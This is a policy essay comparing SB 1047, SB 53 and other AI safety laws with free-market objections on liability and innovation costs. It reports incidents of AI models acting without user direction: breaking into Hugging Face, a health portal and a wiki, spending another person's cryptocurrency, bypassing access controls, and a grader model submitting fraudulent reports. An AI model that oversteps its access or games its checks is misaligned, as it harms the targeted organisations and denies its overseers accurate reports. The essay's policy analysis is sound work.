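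By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most had happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. The table lists four of the incidents that news organisations covered, with the part of SB 1047 most relevant to each.

| Incident | How it came to light | Reported effect | Most relevant duty in SB 1047 |
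|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, a day after making the connection | Break-in at another company, with no sign of changes to public models or datasets | Safety protocol and incident report |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal, June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | Access to aggregate data and file names, but no patient records | Incident report |
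| Cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June | OpenAI discovered it in September | A payment with someone else's money | Incident report, and possibly a penalty |
| German wiki | OpenAI confirmed it after Reuters reported it | Agents took over the site and used it as a message board | Incident report and whistleblower protection |

The details of the Medicare case come from Kanchwala's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, told reporters that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), but he objected that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

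None of these incidents was a critical harm. Some of the conduct arguably fits the bill's category for models acting with limited human oversight, but the reported effects were far below mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

It is doubtful that the bill would have prevented the incidents. It required developers to assess a model before release, but not while they were only training or evaluating it, as OpenAI was doing when its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI would still have needed a safety protocol. A good one might have required stronger barriers between the models and the internet, but the bill left those details largely to the company.

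The bill's 72-hour reporting rule fits these cases better. It required companies to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. There is a good case that the Hugging Face breach did so, while the download of aggregate health statistics is more debatable. A company could not report what it had not noticed, so for the wallet, the 72 hours would presumably have started in September, when OpenAI discovered the payment. OpenAI could also have faced the bill's percentage penalty if a violation of the bill had caused the theft.

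Supporters of regulation quickly cited the Hugging Face breach as evidence that AI can escape human control. Two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, named it as an example when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Ball's description of models that break the law on their own as "the stuff of science fiction" was fair given the public evidence in early 2024, but the incidents have made it outdated.

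Someone who prefers trial and error can point out that the damage was limited and that OpenAI changed its practices, which is how small failures are supposed to make people safer. Forlini reports that the company blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such work.

The delay weakens this reading, because people cannot learn from a failure they have not noticed. In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The model repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, yet an automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. Bengio has argued that training may have rewarded successful cheating in this way and made it more likely the next time. In the most recent incident, on 6 October, a model that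 OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings.

The wiki case is different because some people at OpenAI apparently did know about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. SB 1047's whistleblower protection might have covered employees who took such a case to the attorney general. OpenAI also argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. The bill's 72-hour rule would have set one in California, at least for the most serious cases.

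## Whether to regulate AI models or their uses

Many critics of SB 1047 wanted the law to regulate the uses of AI rather than the capabilities of models, a view someone can hold while accepting that models may be dangerous. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding weaknesses in software. A use is what a person or company does with that capability, such as repairing a bank's software or stealing from the bank. A law on uses would apply to the thief and perhaps the bank, while SB 1047 placed most of its duties on the model's developer.

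### Outputs and capabilities

Adam Thierer defended regulating uses rather than models in an article that R Street published the day after the veto. He wrote that regulation should address "real-world outputs and system performance" and should not "bottle up underlying system capabilities". He thought SB 1047 treated creating a powerful system as risky in itself. Newsom similarly complained that the bill ignored how people used a model.

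R Street's *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation* had already argued that regulators should focus on how AI systems perform, because they can then rely on evidence of harm and design a remedy for it. It argued that inspecting data, code and computing power forces regulators to guess what might go wrong, and that each inspection is another chance to delay a product.

Thierer did not think this would leave AI unregulated. He counted 439 federal departments, plus dozens of independent agencies, with powers they could use on algorithms in their own fields. His main examples were the agencies for aviation, food and drugs, and road safety. In February 2023, the road safety agency required Tesla to recall its self-driving software, and more than 300,000 vehicles needed an update over the internet. He also saw injury law as a safeguard, with trial lawyers "always ready to pounce".

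The Tesla recall is a good example of what Thierer wants, because the agency acted on a product already on the road and the company could correct it. The example is less relevant to the harms SB 1047 addresses, since none of his three agencies is responsible for a general-purpose model that helps someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. The Food and Drug Administration is also an awkward example of permissionless innovation, because it reviews AI medical devices before companies may sell them. Thierer accepts that some of these agencies may already regulate too aggressively.

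### The motor and the teenager's computer

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, argued in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024) for regulating the uses of AI rather than the models. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor, because the motor's maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it. He praised a US Senate bill against sexual deepfakes and federal action against fake product reviews, both of which target specific applications.

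Samuel Hammond applied the same principle to a real crime when he argued that Microsoft was not to blame for the attacks that MafiaBoy, a teenager, launched on websites from a personal computer. Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, he extended this to open models, arguing that if a hacker fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3 to produce malicious code, the hacker is at fault for the damage, not Meta. He saw no reason to abandon this rule for the largest models.

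Both examples are persuasive about ordinary misuse, which the final bill largely took into account. Under the California Legislature's text, a cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it, and a computer that merely runs a hacker's program does neither.

### When there is no user to deter

Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime. Someone willing to kill thousands of people already risks the heaviest penalties, so a further penalty for using AI would probably not deter them. Rules on uses work much better for hospitals, banks and employers, which have money and reputations to lose.

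In other cases there is nobody to punish. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no user had told them to. A year earlier, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) had described this weakness in rules on uses. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argued that a tendency to deceive people would probably develop during training and that users would seldom be able to detect it. The user might even be the victim, and a rule on responsible use does little to protect someone whose AI system is blackmailing them.

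A user also can't compensate the victims of a disaster. At the illustrative value of $10 million per life, 1,000 deaths would be a loss of $10 billion. Hardly any criminal has that much money, but a large developer might.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

Economists often recommend placing liability on the "least cost avoider", whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. The Cato Institute applied this test to a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when users broke securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The institute thought liability should usually stay with the user. A stockbroker has a compliance department, and even an individual can pay for legal advice about one known transaction, while an AI company would have to guard against every possible violation.

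*Principles for product liability with application to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes user error from deliberate misuse. It often makes sense to hold a designer responsible for user error, because the designer can fix a confusing product once and save all its users the trouble of being careful. A user can refrain from deliberate misuse without any effort, whereas a designer trying to prevent it faces an intelligent opponent who can adapt to each safeguard.

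Making whoever could most easily prevent a harm responsible for preventing it may fail with terrorism, because that person may be unwilling to do so. A legislature has to choose among the people who will respond to a law, and for some dangers the developer is probably the best placed of them. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from most hackers through a single decision to limit access. If it had released the model to everyone, thousands of organisations would have had to repair their software quickly.

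The developer doesn't always have this advantage. In Ball's example of the password email, the wastewater plant knows its own systems and can train its staff to recognise a fake message. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) also notes that interventions become less precise the further upstream they apply. If a developer makes its model refuse questions about viruses, it blocks vaccine researchers as well as terrorists.

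### Where the motor analogy breaks

Governments sometimes regulate an ingredient before it is put to a dangerous use. Many countries restrict or record sales of chemicals such as ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that can also be used in bombs, even though most buyers are harmless. Laboratories commonly need authorisation to keep the most dangerous pathogens. The table compares these examples with Ng's motor.

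| | Electric motor | Explosive ingredient | Dangerous pathogen | Advanced AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary uses | Nearly all harmless | Farming and industry | Research and vaccines | Nearly all harmless |
| What it adds to an attack | Little, since substitutes are everywhere | A part that may be hard to replace | Most of the weapon | Depends on the capability |
| Worst result of one misuse | Depends on the rest of the weapon | Many deaths | A pandemic | Disputed |
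| Supplier's control afterwards | None | Little | Little | Considerable, unless it has published the weights |

The motor analogy works for most of what an AI model does. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law article, Ramakrishnan contrasts the ability to send emails very efficiently with the ability to design or make new pathogens without human help. Efficient emailing is useful to a criminal, but nobody could plausibly call it abnormally dangerous, so it resembles a motor. The pathogen ability could plausibly be called abnormally dangerous, which makes it more like a controlled ingredient.

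One model could have both abilities, so a legislature can't classify whole models as motors or pathogens, but it can require developers to look for the few abilities that matter. SB 1047 mostly did this. It used a model's size to decide who had to test, and it directed the tests at particular harms. Experiments have to determine how closely current models resemble pathogens. The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices on its main measure, so the comparison was weak for the models it tested. The evidence on hacking supports the comparison better.

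### Rules on uses and rules for companies

Rules on uses can also be more burdensome than rules on models. Ball and Ramakrishnan gave the example of a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans and other services. Read literally, it might have covered an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the ad. Thierer had a similar worry about Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, although it concerned the effects of AI on people. Regulating uses therefore doesn't satisfy him if the rules still require costly assessments in advance.

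Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticized SB 1047's approach. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing on each question after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding but almost certainly used too little training computing for the bill to cover it. A threshold based on training computing can miss such a model. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would have a worse flaw, because developers could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities.

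Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, for example companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would leave small companies alone and could cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems. It could also miss a cheap but dangerous model from a small company. They left open how strict the duties should be but wanted a regime that could act before harm occurred. That puts Ball closer to SB 1047's supporters than his writing in early 2024 did.

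### What injury law already demands

Thierer relied on injury law as an alternative to the bill. Brookings thought that developers already owed reasonable care under that law and concluded that SB 1047 "largely clarifies" what such care means for the largest models. On this view, a developer that carelessly released a dangerous model could have to pay for the resulting injuries with or without the bill.

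Ng seems to want much less liability than this. Ramakrishnan cites one of Ng's social media posts as an example of the view that developers should never be liable for misuse of their models, and calls that view "indefensible".

But existing law is less certain than Thierer's article suggests. R Street's list of available remedies includes product liability, but according to Ramakrishnan no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. Only ordinary negligence clearly applies to AI developers. Courts also hesitate to blame a seller for a customer's wrongdoing. For example, they have ruled that car dealers need not check whether buyers have driving licences. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* predicts that a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if someone then got around its safeguards.

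Not all free-market writers welcome injury law. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in Ball's newsletter, notes that Covid vaccines, rocket launches and social media all have liability waivers, and argues that lawsuits could halt software's dynamism. According to Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, Kevin Frazier, who hosted the podcast on which Ball discussed the bill, thinks it is premature to rely on existing injury law while AI norms are still forming.

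In *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, Rinehart (2024) objected that nobody could apply "reasonableness" to the end of the world. He quoted a reader of Astral Codex Ten who used the Learned Hand formula, which requires any precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. The reader calculated that if AI had a 10 percent chance of causing a $100 trillion loss, the law would require any precaution costing up to $10 trillion.

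That figure assumes that the precaution would remove all of the danger. If it removed only a thousandth of the danger, the limit would be $10 billion. Existing negligence law uses the same formula, so if the result still seems absurd, the objection applies to Thierer's alternative as well as to the bill.

### What the statute would have added

Under injury law alone, a developer may not learn what reasonable care required until someone has been hurt and a court has decided the case. SB 1047 would have set specific duties in advance, backed by a published protocol and yearly audits. Brookings therefore understated the change when it said that the bill mostly clarified existing law. The general standard of care was old, but a careless company could have violated the new duties without injuring anyone.

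A duty to test and keep records would also have made it harder for developers to deliberately avoid learning about their products' risks. Ramakrishnan points out that fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason not to investigate its own product, since victims could use its findings against it. This matters more for AI than for most products because AI developers have much of the expertise needed to discover the risks.

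The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in return for using the model, so a developer could not have used its terms of service to make customers pay for its own violations.

### Paying for harm or for skipped precautions

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, supported the bill but thought it set the wrong test for liability. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, first published by Lawfare, Weil (2024) objected that developers would be liable only if they skipped precautions, and not for the harm itself. He was writing about the spring version, but the criticism mostly applies to the final one too.

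If a developer followed the best practices of its time and its model still helped someone kill thousands of people, through a flaw no expert had anticipated, the attorney general would have great difficulty proving a violation. Weil would make the developer pay anyway, under strict liability. He argued that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, so the law should reward companies for inventing better precautions as well as for adopting known ones. He compared AI with blasting and hazardous waste disposal, which remain dangerous even when everyone is careful.

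| | Existing negligence law | SB 1047, final text | Weil's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Careless conduct that causes injury | A violation of the bill's duties | Harm from the model's dangerous nature |
| Careful developer whose model causes a disaster | Probably owes nothing | Probably owes nothing | Pays |
| Check before harm | None required | Tests, protocol and audits | The bill's precautions, plus an insurer's approval for riskier models |

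Strict liability alone is in one way closer to permissionless innovation than SB 1047 was, because a developer could release what it liked and pay for any damage later. It could still discourage useful products. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a medical chatbot that makes a plausible but wrong diagnosis. If its developer must pay for every death caused by such an error but does not collect the full value of the lives the chatbot saves, the developer may make it refuse to help. This is a good reason not to apply strict liability to everything a model does, but a weaker reason to reject a narrow rule for abilities such as designing pathogens. Ramakrishnan notes, however, that courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to their users.

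Neither negligence nor strict liability works well when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a company has $50 billion, and a precaution would reduce the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $500 million to society, but at most $50 million to the company's owners, because the company can lose only its $50 billion. The owners would refuse to spend $100 million on it even if they were certain to lose in court after a disaster.

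Weil recognised this problem and proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, and compulsory insurance for developers of models with potentially hazardous abilities. Those developers would have to persuade an insurer to cover them before releasing the models, which is closer to asking permission than anything in the final SB 1047. Ramakrishnan concluded that liability needs to be combined with rules that apply before harm occurs, partly because a company that already faces ruinous claims may take even greater risks to save itself. Requiring the company to take the $100 million precaution in advance would avoid the problem of its limited assets, provided that somebody knows which precaution to require.

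## What safety duties cost innovation

The free-market case rests partly on the empirical claim that precaution usually loses more in innovation than it saves in prevented harm. On this view, *C* in the cost-benefit rule is large and consists mostly of useful products that arrive late or never, with tests and paperwork a minor part. California has had a law on frontier models in force since January 2026, so people can now compare the claim with some experience.

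### Cato's account of opportunity cost

In June 2025 the Cato Institute published *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, a policy analysis by Joshua Levine that makes the claim at length. Levine considers a rule's opportunity cost, or what people give up because of it. In the short run, this is the expense of administering the rule plus the output lost because of it. In the long run, it is the products and companies that are never created.

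Levine drew on other people's research about regulation and growth rather than trying to measure how much safety duties hinder innovation himself. He sorted state laws into three groups: studies of AI, liability for AI-generated content, and rules on models. He thought rules on models posed the greatest threat because they burden the technology itself, which has uses in every industry. His main estimate of the growth at stake comes from Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions, whose forecasts he called "incredibly bullish". They projected that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 percent within a few years.

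Estimating a law's cost from a forecast of AI's value requires knowing how much of that value the law would delay or prevent. If world output is about $100 trillion a year, the low end of the forecast is $2 trillion a year, and delaying all of it by one day would cost about $5.5 billion. The table below applies the earlier cost-benefit rule to hypothetical cases. In each case, the law removes 10 percent of one year's risk of a catastrophe that would cost $500 billion.

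| What the law costs that year | Amount | The law pays if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and paperwork only | $50 million | 0.1% |
| A week's delay to one model that provides 1 percent of AI's gains | $380 million | 0.8% |
| A day's delay to all of AI's gains | $5.5 billion | 11% |
| A month's delay to all of AI's gains | $167 billion | Never |

Free-market writers are right that delay can cost far more than compliance, but its cost depends almost entirely on how long the delay is and how much it holds up. Levine estimates neither. The last two rows are also extreme, because if a safety law held back one company's new model, people could keep using its previous model or a competitor's.

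Levine's best examples concern different kinds of law from SB 1047. He warns against requiring approval every time a manufacturer alters a model or uses it for a new task, but SB 1047 would not have required this. He also criticises Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which applies to businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it. He mentions SB 1047 only briefly, as a bill whose opponents feared it would favour large companies with big legal departments.

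He argues that broader rules have larger opportunity costs because they affect more uses. How this applies to frontier models is unclear, since a law about them binds very few companies, but many products depend on those companies' models. His paper gives legislators good reason to ask about hidden costs, but they can't use it to estimate how large those costs would have been under SB 1047.

### The comparison with Europe

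Most of Levine's evidence that safety duties greatly harm innovation comes from Europe. The seven largest American technology companies are together worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the European Union. Of the world's 50 largest technology companies, 36 are American and 3 are European. In 2023 investors put 165 percent more venture capital into American startups than into European ones. Levine calls the EU's approach to regulation "a key culprit" in this gap.

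The gap is real, but regulation is only one of many differences between the two economies. A European startup that wants to grow has to deal with many languages and national markets, bankruptcy and employment laws that vary by country, and a smaller pool of venture capital. Some of Europe's most ambitious founders move to the United States because the investors and engineers are already there, which widens the gap.

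The timing also counts against blaming recent laws. Microsoft and Apple date from the 1970s, and Amazon and Google from the 1990s, long before the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, so it could have caused a gap in venture capital in 2023 only by making investors nervous in advance. Older European rules may have contributed, but these figures can't isolate their effect.

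Comparing states within the US gives the opposite result from comparing America with Europe. Levine complains of California's "penchant for expansive regulation", yet most of the world's leading AI companies are based there. This does not show that regulation attracts AI companies. They are probably there because of the universities, the investors and each other, and similar advantages may explain much of America's lead over Europe.

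Comparing one company's behaviour under two sets of rules would be more informative. Levine makes one such claim, that the AI Act is already discouraging leading developers from launching products in Europe. If a developer releases a product in America but not in Europe, a shortage of venture capital can hardly be the reason, and the people who lose out are easy to identify. The developer might be reacting to privacy or competition law, or trying to put pressure on regulators. Still, this is better evidence that safety duties hinder innovation than the market values are, although it concerns European law and not SB 1047.

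### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Governor of California (2025) said the law would help the state "both boost innovation and protect public safety".

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text of SB 53. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of such models must report incidents and publish a shorter description of each model. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a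 single incident. The model would have to contribute by giving expert help with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Protocol that had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Published framework that describes the company's own approach |
| Dangerous model | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban |
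| Shutdown | Developer must be able to carry out a full shutdown | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents |
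| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 therefore kept the published plans, the incident reports and a narrower whistleblower protection. It also required companies to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It dropped the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

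A weaker version of the ban may remain, however, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If a company's framework rules out releasing models above some level of danger, releasing one anyway would break the law. But the fine would be at most $1 million per violation, and the company could change its framework first if it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

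SB 53 also shifts the burden of proof to the company in whistleblower cases. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The law doesn't require a developer to prove that a model is safe.

Legislators weakened SB 53 considerably in its last weeks. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments that September removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes these changes to lobbying by the technology industry. The legislature's analysts called the result "a very light-touch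 approach", which is hard to dispute.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained that this version was closer to SB 1047 because it would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the amendment, signed in March 2026, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", whose law does not prohibit releasing such models.

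New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the law covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must also register with a new state office. In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

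Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires an independent auditor to examine developers' safety practices. No other American jurisdiction requires this, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). When the law takes effect in 2027, it will be the first American test of mandatory audits, one of the main duties that California dropped.

The European Union has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its availability in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even so, developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

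### How free-market writers judged the new laws

R Street was as critical of SB 53 as it had been of SB 1047. Its *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor* called the bill "scaled-back but still problematic" because it gave state agencies "broad authority to unilaterally decide whether new AI products are safe".

The law contradicts R Street's description. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and it may let companies meet the reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, but only the legislature can make them. The attorney general can sue a company for failing to publish its documents, report an incident or follow its own framework, or for making misleading statements, but a court decides the case. None of these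 three offices can approve a model or order a company to withdraw one. R Street's description comes closer to the European Commission's powers.

The op-ed's other argument, about the combined cost of AI laws, is better. California passed many of them in 2025, on subjects from chatbots for children to algorithmic pricing, and R Street feared that together they could amount to the death of AI innovation "by a thousand cuts". A company has to comply with all of these laws, so the total cost can be high even if each law is cheap to follow. This is a reason to count the total cost, though it doesn't show that SB 53 contributes much to it.

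R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* objected that bad state laws spread, citing New York's imitation of California. It argued that catastrophic risks are "best left to federal policymakers", who have better information and the necessary security clearances. This is an objection to state legislation, so someone who accepts it could still support the same duties in a federal law.

Some evidence supports the worry about laws spreading. Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped, and Governor Hochul said in September 2026 that New York might require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). But California's example also made New York's law milder.

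R Street also promotes a study by the American Consumer Institute, which it summarises in *The AI Terrible Ten*. The Institute chose the RAISE Act as the worst state law on frontier model safety. It chose a Hawaii bill for a separate category, frameworks based on the precautionary principle.

Other writers with free-market sympathies were more favourable. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In his Cato paper, finished before SB 53 passed, Levine accepted that oversight and transparency "can be important tools", but warned that as requirements grow more complex, they favour companies with large legal teams.

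Dean Ball joined the advisory group for *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how to implement SB 53, while he was at the Foundation for American Innovation. He has since moved to OpenAI. The study calls SB 53 "a critical first step", though Ball may not agree with all of its conclusions. But SB 53's revenue test resembles the approach Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025, which was to regulate large companies and leave small ones alone.

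### What companies have paid so far

The legislature's analysts estimated that SB 53 would cost the Office of Emergency Services perhaps a few million dollars a year, and the Department of Technology perhaps hundreds of thousands. These costs to the state are small, but the free-market argument is about costs to developers and their customers.

A safety law's cost to developers is what it adds to their existing spending. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* likewise found that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. If they do follow these practices, the law adds little cost until one of them wants to stop. Anthropic thought competition might give companies a reason to do so.

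In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association argued that quarterly summaries of internal risks were unnecessary and that 15 days was too short for a full investigation. They also objected that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine, and wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so a single fine would hardly ruin it.

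The same groups complained that SB 53 exempted small companies from too much, arguing that a small developer can build a dangerous model and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their complaint is nearly the opposite of the concern that safety laws overburden startups, and a legislature can't fully address both. A high revenue threshold protects small companies from compliance costs but leaves their models mostly unregulated.

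The costs have also been low because SB 53 has required little in practice. At a state hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local. The law requires a report if losing control of a model causes death or injury. It requires a report of deception by a model only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The September 2025 amendments made the law cheaper to comply with partly by narrowing these definitions, which also made it less useful when something went wrong.

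Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this problem, arguing that the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If nobody checks compliance, companies can spend little on it or ignore the law, so low costs in SB 53's first year are weak evidence of what it would cost if the state enforced it vigorously.

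Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department referred to California law generally when describing the inquiry, which is not enough evidence to count it as a burden imposed by SB 53.

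OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that it did not expect such duties to cripple its research. It had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

There are less flattering explanations, though. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing failure, and Levine warns that established companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In June, OpenAI had also proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preventing states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). It may have thought a moderate national rule was worth accepting to avoid many different state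 ones.

### Why frequent releases do not settle the matter

Developers released new models often in 2026. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI made "striking advances" in mathematics, coding and other areas in the year after SB 53 passed. Both facts count against the most alarming predictions so far, including R Street's, but they don't show that the law placed no burden on innovation.

Free-market writers are right that a busy industry may still be less inventive than it would have been without safety duties. If a company released six models in 2026 but would have released seven without SB 53, nobody could point to the missing model. The same applies to a feature that an engineer never proposed because the legal department would have objected.

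The rapid pace of releases also has other causes, including enormous investment and fierce competition between a few companies. The industry's boom therefore doesn't show that SB 53 did no harm, just as the smaller size of Europe's technology companies doesn't show that European law is to blame, because too many other things differ in both cases.

SB 53 is also a poor stand-in for SB 1047. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) lists bans on deployment, mandatory audits and a regulatory board among the provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 lacks. These were some of the provisions most likely to delay a release. Nobody knows how often the bans would have stopped a model's deployment, or how long lawyers would have argued over whether a risk was unreasonable.

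The laws available for study are probably less burdensome than the bills that critics defeated, because legislators find it easier to pass duties that companies already accept. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks, which the leading companies were already publishing.

The benefits of precaution, like its costs to innovation, are hard to see. If a security measure stops a thief from stealing a model, or a test leads a company to fix a dangerous model before release, the public may never learn that anything was prevented. A fair comparison requires estimating both the inventions and the disasters that a law prevented, without assuming that there were none of either because nobody saw any.

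Developers could improve the evidence by recording how many days each legally required step delayed a release and which steps they would have taken anyway. Researchers could also check whether companies keep training runs just below 10^26 operations, or delay buying other firms to keep their combined revenue below $500 million. Once Illinois's audits begin, researchers could compare release dates before and after. But the largest developers will all come under the law at about the same time, leaving few similar companies outside it for comparison.
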